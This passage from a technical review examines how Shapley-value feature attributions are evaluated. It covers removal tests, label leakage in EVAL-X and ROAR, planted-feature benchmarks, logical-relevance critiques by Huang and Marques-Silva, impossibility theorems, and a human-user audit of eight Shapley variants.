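where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p comes from a surrogate. A feature scores well if it brings the prediction closer to the one from the complete input, even if that means lowering the probability of the most likely class. In the two-feature example, x₁ now ranks first whichever class is true. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate the same scores in one pass.

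These are still Shapley values, but they add up to the total reduction in divergence rather than the probability of a class, and they don't show which class a feature supports.

The experiments used heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. The inclusion score was the log-likelihood of the true label. When testers explained the true class, many of the seven class-dependent methods scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not.

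Errors in the evaluation model could also push a score above the complete-input score, since the model may predict better from some partial inputs than from complete ones. The distribution-aware methods indicate roughly how large this error is. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries rose slightly above the complete-input score, which would be impossible on average with an ideal evaluation model. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, which suggested to the researchers that leakage was the main cause of their excess.

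The argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out evaluation error. The methods select different features, and the evaluation model may make larger errors on the subsets chosen by class-dependent methods. Puli and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, later cited the retinal experiment as a case where errors in the evaluation model made small subsets score higher than the full input. They didn't say which explainers they meant.

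Using the predicted class instead of the true one removes the explainer's access to the label. The inclusion AUCs for the two matched pairs of Shapley explainers were then:

| Explainer | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| KernelSHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |

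The distribution-aware version did better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third. FastSHAP-KL had the largest gain, on retinal photographs. The confidence intervals for SHAP-KL and KernelSHAP-S overlap on retinal photographs and discharge summaries. In theory, a distribution-aware ranking has the best inclusion AUC on this measure. But neither SHAP-KL nor FastSHAP-KL optimises the AUC directly, so a class-dependent method can still score higher.

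### Does agreement with the predicted class avoid the problem?

FastSHAP's image tests used the original model's predicted class, which prevents the kind of leakage that depends on knowing the true label. But the selected features can still give the predicted class a higher probability than the full set of features does. In the earlier four-feature example, the top three features give the positive class a probability of 0.96, while all four give it 0.90, because the last feature lowers the probability.

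Agreement accuracy can't reveal this exaggeration, since probabilities of 0.96 and 0.90 both count as a match. It also can't show the warning sign of a subset scoring higher than the complete input, because the complete input agrees with itself by definition, apart from small differences between the original and evaluation models. To detect overconfidence, a tester has to plot the probability or measure how far the whole set of class probabilities is from the original.

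An explanation can also reveal the class without using anything about how the model reached it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this with film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. From each review, they selected the words most typical of the model's predicted label in the training data. An EVAL-X model identified the true label with 61.5% accuracy from one word, 83.7% from ten and 92.4% from 100. The original model's accuracy on complete reviews was 92.5%.

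Hsia and colleagues consider this a failure of EVAL-X, which they say should have detected the encoding. Their criticism is only partly fair, because a word such as "wonderful" is real evidence that a review is positive, and the evaluation model should use it. But their result shows that a high inclusion score isn't enough to establish faithfulness, since the same words would have been selected for any model that predicted the same label.

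They also searched for words that would make the evaluation model predict the desired label. When they had access to that model, one word per review was enough to match the original accuracy. When they didn't, they trained four similar models and used their votes, and the evaluation model was still 84.0% accurate from one word. Keeping the evaluation model secret is therefore not a complete safeguard if others can train similar models.

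### Are exclusion tests exposed too?

An exclusion test catches the blank-pixel code whether or not the tester retrains the model. Removing a blank pixel leaves the animal visible, so the original model's prediction stays the same and the explainer gets a bad score. If the tester retrains the model, the score is still bad because the position of the missing pixel reveals the class and keeps accuracy high.

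Other kinds of leakage can improve an exclusion score. In the two-feature example from *Don't be fooled*, removing the top-ranked feature for the true class leaves an average log-likelihood of −0.794, which is worse than the −0.693 obtained with no features at all. This happens because the test removes the evidence for the true class and leaves the evidence against it.

Hidden features cause a different problem. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, two showing a colour and two showing an animal. The colour determined whether the upper or lower animal gave the image its label. They scored several explanations with ROAR, the removal test that retrains the model, and with EVAL-X. Higher scores are better in both columns.

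| Explanation selects | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 |
| Relevant animal only | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| Lower animal every time | 0.59 | −0.61 |
| Patches that encode the class by position | 0.51 | −0.69 |

The second explanation leaves out the colour, although the colour determined which animal to select. ROAR still gives it the best possible score, because the colour can't predict the label once the relevant animal is removed. EVAL-X scores it only slightly lower than the complete explanation.

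Shapley values can produce the same kind of selection. In a simpler version of the problem, each of the three features is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the exact conditional Shapley values for class 1 are 0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. An explanation limited to the top feature shows a and hides c, while one limited to the top two shows both.

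Someone who controls the original model can also manipulate exclusion tests run on it by making it respond differently to partial inputs. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognised texts with the top-ranked words removed and changed the model's confidence on them. Comprehensiveness, the text version of an exclusion score, rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations on film reviews. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's score of 0.38 without the manipulation. The model's accuracy on complete reviews did not change. An evaluation model that learns only from the original model's outputs on complete inputs would largely avoid this manipulation.

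### When an explanation of one class is the right one

Class-dependent explanations are useful when the question is about one class. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacterial growth needs features that raise the probability of that outcome, and SHAP-KL would mix them with features that lower it. Jethani and colleagues give this example and recommend explaining the same class for every input in such cases. They leave open how best to evaluate these explanations.

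Someone who asks why a model labelled a photograph "dog" instead of "cat" also needs a class-specific answer. Leaving out the evidence for "cat" is a problem only if the reader takes the selected features as a summary of everything the model considered. Showing the model's actual probability and the features with negative scores would make that mistake less likely. Comparing explanations for every class would give a fuller picture, but would be a lot of work for the reader when there are many classes.

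### Later tests for leakage

Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the class. But when neither of two explanations reaches that score, one that encodes the class can still score higher than one that doesn't. In the patch experiment, showing only the relevant animal, which hides the colour, scored higher than always showing the lower animal. Puli and colleagues' alternative score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information that the choice of features adds about the class. This reduced the score for showing only the relevant animal from −0.41 to −0.87, below the −0.61 for always showing the lower one.

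REAL-X, limited to one patch, also hid the colour on every image, partly because one patch can't show both the colour and the animal. Puli and colleagues found the same behaviour in explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, followed by a final sentence that could tell the reader to swap the two. They told it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but not the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

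STRIPE-X has to estimate its penalty with another trained model, so it too can make mistakes. It is also strict, because with a large enough penalty, an explanation that always shows the same useless feature scores higher than an informative one that leaks slightly.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested for leakage without relying on a trained evaluation model. They used ten binary features and a known formula for the label, so they could closely approximate the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible under the formula if the predictor uses only those features' values.

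The SUWR paper proves that a selector avoids leakage only if the probability of choosing a set of features depends on nothing except the values in that set. SUWR therefore reveals features one at a time and bases each choice on the values already revealed. No values have been revealed before the first choice, so its probabilities are the same for every input. A Shapley ranking uses the whole input from the start, so its top-k sets will usually fail this condition. An evaluation model trained on random masks can't decode a prediction from the positions of the selected features, but it can still give a high score to a selection that hides contrary evidence. SUWR avoids both problems, but it trains its own predictor, so in the paper's experiments it explained that predictor instead of an existing model.

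## Do the test results agree with known answers and with human users?

The test results agree only partly with known answers and with human users. Some explainers that do well on removal tests also do well by other standards, but those standards have weaknesses too. The standards researchers have used are artificial data with planted answers, a logical definition of which features matter, and the judgements of people who read the explanations.

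### Planted features

A researcher who generates the data knows which features determine the target and can check whether an explainer ranks them highest. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, did this for PKeX-Shapley, an algorithm for models that compare the input with their training examples. The output of such a model is

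f(x) = Σ αₘ × k₁ₘ × k₂ₘ × … × k_dₘ, over all training examples m

where αₘ is the weight of example m and each factor k measures how similar the input is to that example on one feature. To remove a feature, PKeX-Shapley replaces its factor with 1 in every term. This requires no replacement values, and the computing time for exact Shapley values grows with d² instead of 2^d. The meaning of "missing" is odd, however. With the most common similarity measure, a factor of 1 means that two values are identical, so removing a feature treats the input as matching every training example on that feature at once.

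The researchers made three datasets, each with 1,000 rows and 50 features, of which only the first 17 affected the target. The target was a polynomial of degree 5, a polynomial of degree 10, or exp(−Σx²), summed over the 17 active features. They trained a support vector regression model on each dataset, explained 100 test inputs, and counted how many active features ranked in the top 17. A random ranking would place 34% of them there on average.

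PKeX-Shapley matched or beat the four sampling-based explainers on all three targets, and three of the four did worse as the target became more complex. It took about two seconds per input, while the others took around 30 seconds with 500 sampled sets. The others filled in missing features with background data, so they were estimating different Shapley values, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from sampling error. The experiment also didn't include inclusion or exclusion tests, so it doesn't show whether PKeX-Shapley would have done best on those too.

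Recovering the planted features is also an imperfect goal, because the explainer is supposed to explain the trained model, which may use different features from the 17 that generated the data. The model can miss a weak signal, pick up noise from an inactive feature, or rely on a column correlated with an active one, and an explainer loses points for reporting any of these correctly. The planted answer also applies to the whole dataset, while an attribution applies to one input, for which an active feature may have almost no effect.

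The exponential target shows that a model may not use the features that generated its data. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, as in another of the paper's experiments, the target averages about 0.00009 and is usually much smaller. Unless someone rescales it, a model can fit it well by always predicting roughly zero. If the model ignored its input entirely, every feature would get a score of zero. Software that breaks ties in column order would then pick all 17 active features, because they are the first 17 columns. Shuffling the columns would prevent this. Testers should also report how well the model predicts new data, since the planted features are a reasonable answer key only if the model has learned to use them.

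### Planted patterns in time series

Kim and Park (2026) used both a removal test and planted answers in *GroupSegment-SHAP*. Their explainer, GS-SHAP, handles data in which several variables change over time, such as readings from a phone's motion sensors. It groups variables that depend on each other and splits each group's history wherever its behaviour changes. Each resulting block counts as one feature in the Shapley calculation.

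For the removal test, Kim and Park converted every explainer's scores to one score per cell, where a cell is one variable at one time step. On four real datasets, they replaced the highest-scoring cells with averages and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. A larger rise is better, unlike exclusion AUC, where lower is better.

To test against planted answers, they generated series with 12 variables in four groups and 100 time steps in five segments. One or two blocks determined the target, and one version of the data added correlated patterns that had no effect on the target. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells in both the planted pattern and the explainer's selection, divided by the number in either. The table shows the removal results for two of the real datasets and the average IoU on the artificial data.

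| Explainer | Removal, human activity | Removal, power system | IoU, planted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.403 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.324 |
| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.085 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.081 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.912 | 17.344 | 0.085 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.080 |

GS-SHAP ranked first in every test, including on the two datasets not shown. The tests agree only weakly on how the other methods rank. TSHAP's removal score on the activity data was almost six times KernelSHAP's, but the two recovered the planted patterns about equally badly. TSHAP also had a better removal score than SequenceSHAP on the power data, but SequenceSHAP's IoU on the artificial series was nearly four times TSHAP's. Some of this disagreement may come from the datasets, because the removal scores and the IoU were measured on different data. Running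 the removal test on the artificial series as well would show whether it does.

Kim and Park acknowledge that the planted patterns may favour GS-SHAP, because the patterns are blocks of the kind GS-SHAP is designed to detect. An explainer that gives each time step a single score across all variables can't outline a pattern confined to three variables, even if it estimates its Shapley values accurately.

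The removal test may also favour blocks, for the same reason that the retraining tests probably favoured smooth maps. On the activity data, KernelSHAP also had to score 1,152 cells with the same number of model evaluations that GS-SHAP used for about 36 blocks, so its poor results may reflect estimation error more than a bad choice of features.

### Logically irrelevant features

For a small Boolean model, in which every feature is 0 or 1, researchers can work out exactly which features can matter, and so avoid the gap between data and model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal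 sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

On 3,200 inputs from six small Boolean datasets, the SHAP package ranked all the features in the same order as exact Shapley values only 113 times. Even the exact values can give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score and a relevant feature a score of zero.

In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that this can happen with any number of features from four up, and that the irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute Shapley value. Their four-feature example outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

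Take the input (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the output is 0. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees that output, since exactly two of them can't then be 1. No smaller set does, and no other minimal set exists, so feature 4 is irrelevant. For the Shapley values, the missing features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v(S) is the average output:

| How many of features 1–3 are known | v without feature 4 | v with feature 4 | Effect of adding feature 4 |
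|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4's Shapley value is the unweighted average of the last column, 0.17. The Shapley values must sum to 0 − 0.1875 = −0.1875, so the other three features get about −0.12 each. Feature 4 therefore ranks first by absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

However, these scores explain the output 1, and the model predicted 0. For the predicted class, every sign flips, so features 1 to 3 score 0.12 each and feature 4 scores −0.17. A signed ranking then puts the irrelevant feature last, as it does in the paper's other two examples that contain both relevant and irrelevant features. With enough features, one can construct a function for which the signed ranking fails too, but the published examples are less worrying for testers who rank by signed score.

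### Would a removal test notice?

It would in the four-feature example, if it tracks the probability. The table replaces missing features with the same averages and shows the probability of class 0.

| | Absolute ranking (4, 1, 2, 3) | Signed ranking (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 features | 0.81, 0.63, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.81, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Remove 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 features | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.81 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.63, 0.81 |
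| Inclusion AUC | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Exclusion AUC | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The absolute ranking does worse on both tests. Agreement accuracy would hardly show the difference, because the probability of class 0 never falls below 0.5.

A removal test can also miss a mismatch between Shapley values and logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model that returns feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and feature 3 if feature 1 is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 are enough to guarantee that output, so all three features are relevant. But their Shapley values are 0, 0.375 and 0.125. Feature 1 gets 0 because knowing it raises the expected output when only feature 2 is known, lowers it by the same amount when only feature 3 is known, and otherwise makes no difference.

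The Shapley ranking here is 2, 3, 1. Keeping features in that order gives average outputs of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and removing them in that order gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. No other ranking does better at any step of either test. Both tests therefore give the best possible score to an attribution that assigns no importance to a relevant feature.

### Is logical relevance the right standard?

Relevance concerns guarantees, while the Shapley value measures average effects. In the four-feature example, feature 4 is redundant once the other three are known, but it is still informative about the prediction when it is the only known feature. Class 0 is certain if feature 4 is 0 and has a probability of 0.625 if it is 1. Feature 4 also changes v in three of the four rows above, so its non-zero score doesn't contradict the null-player axiom.

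Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature is never needed, either to keep the prediction or to change it, so investigating it first is a mistake. The argument is strong when the user wants a rule that always holds, as in a safety check. It is weaker for models that people use on ordinary data, because such a rule has to cover every combination of values, including those that never occur. A feature that raises the probability of the prediction from 0.6 to 0.99 may still be irrelevant if other features can guarantee the prediction.

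The choice of value function explains much of the conflict. Suppose v(S) is 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never changes v, so it gets zero, and every relevant feature gets a positive score. In the four-feature example, features 1 to 3 would each get 1/3. The critique therefore applies more to the average-output value function than to Shapley's rule. However, such scores would be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva show that for one common class of Boolean circuits, no fast method can give zero to all the irrelevant features and no others unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

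A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), responds to further objections, including that relevance should depend only on the sufficient sets with the fewest features, not on every sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. It argues that this change would not affect its conclusions. It also reports that Shapley values don't correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction.

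Another objection is that the example models are small and artificial. The theorems for larger models show only that bad cases exist. They prove that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by absolute value in at least 1 of the 65,536 functions with four features, and in at least 15 of the roughly 4.3 billion with five. Huang and Marques-Silva call these bounds fairly loose, and after searching small functions they described such problems as "not at all uncommon". Neither the bounds nor the search measures how often the problems occur in models trained on real data.

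### What Shapley values can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It applies to moderately flexible model classes, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

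They treat the inference as a yes-or-no test. Someone looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has a certain behaviour near the input, such as rising when a feature rises. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct "yes" for the hardest model that has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability of a correct "no" for the hardest model that lacks it. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

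A coin toss reaches 1, so in the worst case the attribution adds nothing.

Two models with one feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Value of the feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The Shapley value is 1 for both models, because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so a loan applicant who wanted a higher score would need to increase the feature under model A and decrease it under model B. Averaging over many baselines doesn't solve the problem in general, since a change in a flexible model's behaviour close to the input can be offset by a change elsewhere.

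An exclusion test doesn't help here, because it replaces 1 with 0 and both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0. The test correctly measures the effect of that replacement, but it never runs either model at 1.1.

Removal tests can, however, provide information that Shapley values lack. The two earlier three-feature games have identical Shapley values, but a test that keeps features 1 and 3 distinguishes them. Such a test measures the model's response directly, but only for the feature sets it tries and the replacement values it uses.

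Someone who wants to know the effect of a small change can make small changes and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct, repeated evaluation once the user has defined the question. It takes few runs for one feature, but more for combinations of many features.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that Shapley values are usually misleading. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. But the scores alone don't show whether the model is linear.

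### An audit with human users

A test score might still be useful if it predicted which explanations help people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* checked this with eight kinds of Shapley value. Four use value functions described earlier: a baseline of zeros, a baseline of averages, the marginal average and the conditional average. The other four fill in missing features differently:

- The uniform version draws each value at random from a set range.
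- The joint-marginal version draws each missing value separately, ignoring all correlations.
- The counterfactual version uses altered inputs that receive a chosen prediction.
- The filtered version uses only rows whose predictions fall within a chosen range.

The study used one dataset on maternal health, two on credit, one on income, and one on card fraud, with 6 to 54 features each. For each dataset the researchers trained a logistic regression and a model based on decision trees. A neural network trained much like FastSHAP then estimated each kind of Shapley value.

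Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's risk score, a chart of the four features with the largest absolute attributions, and short sentences generated from those attributions. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. For comparison, some cases came with no explanation.

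The removal tests measured the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. With H(k) as the entropy of the prediction after k removals, the deletion score was

1 − average over k of ( H(k) − H(0) ) / ( H(d) − H(0) )

so a lower score means that uncertainty rose sooner. A two-class model is equally uncertain at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so this score can overlook a removal that completely reverses the prediction. The insertion score measured how fast confidence returned, and higher is better.

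The human results below are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.2 means that the odds were 20% higher than without an explanation. For the clarity results, the comparison is with the average explanation instead.

| Version | Deletion | Insertion | Correct decision | Rated clear | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
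| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

People found the two versions with the best insertion scores, filtered and zero baseline, the least clear. The zero baseline also had the best deletion score, yet the median decision took about 16% longer with it than with no explanation. Joint-marginal values were the clearest, although their insertion score tied for the lowest. An analysis of individual cases that adjusted for difficulty and experience also found no positive link between the standard measures and either clarity or confidence.

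None of the eight versions reliably improved decisions, so we cannot tell whether the tests can identify explanations that do. The estimates are also imprecise. For joint-marginal values, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio of a correct decision, so a useful benefit or a modest harm remains possible.

The audit attributes the differences between versions to their definitions, since it considers the networks' estimates accurate. That accuracy is doubtful for two of the versions. The networks identified the correct top feature in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. People may therefore have been rating estimation errors along with the definitions.

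Participants also saw only four features, or 7% of the 54 in the fraud data, while the removal scores depend on the full ranking. Inclusion and exclusion tests of just those four features would be a fairer predictor of how people react to the chart.

Even then, users might rate a faithful explanation poorly. If a model relies on a strange combination of features, an accurate explanation may confuse them, while a familiar but wrong one may seem clear. Users' confidence is an even less reliable guide to quality. Conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline values all raised confidence substantially without a reliable gain in accuracy, so the audit warns that explanations can lead people to trust a model too much. It recommends using deletion scores to debug explanations of a model, and user tests to find out whether those explanations help people.
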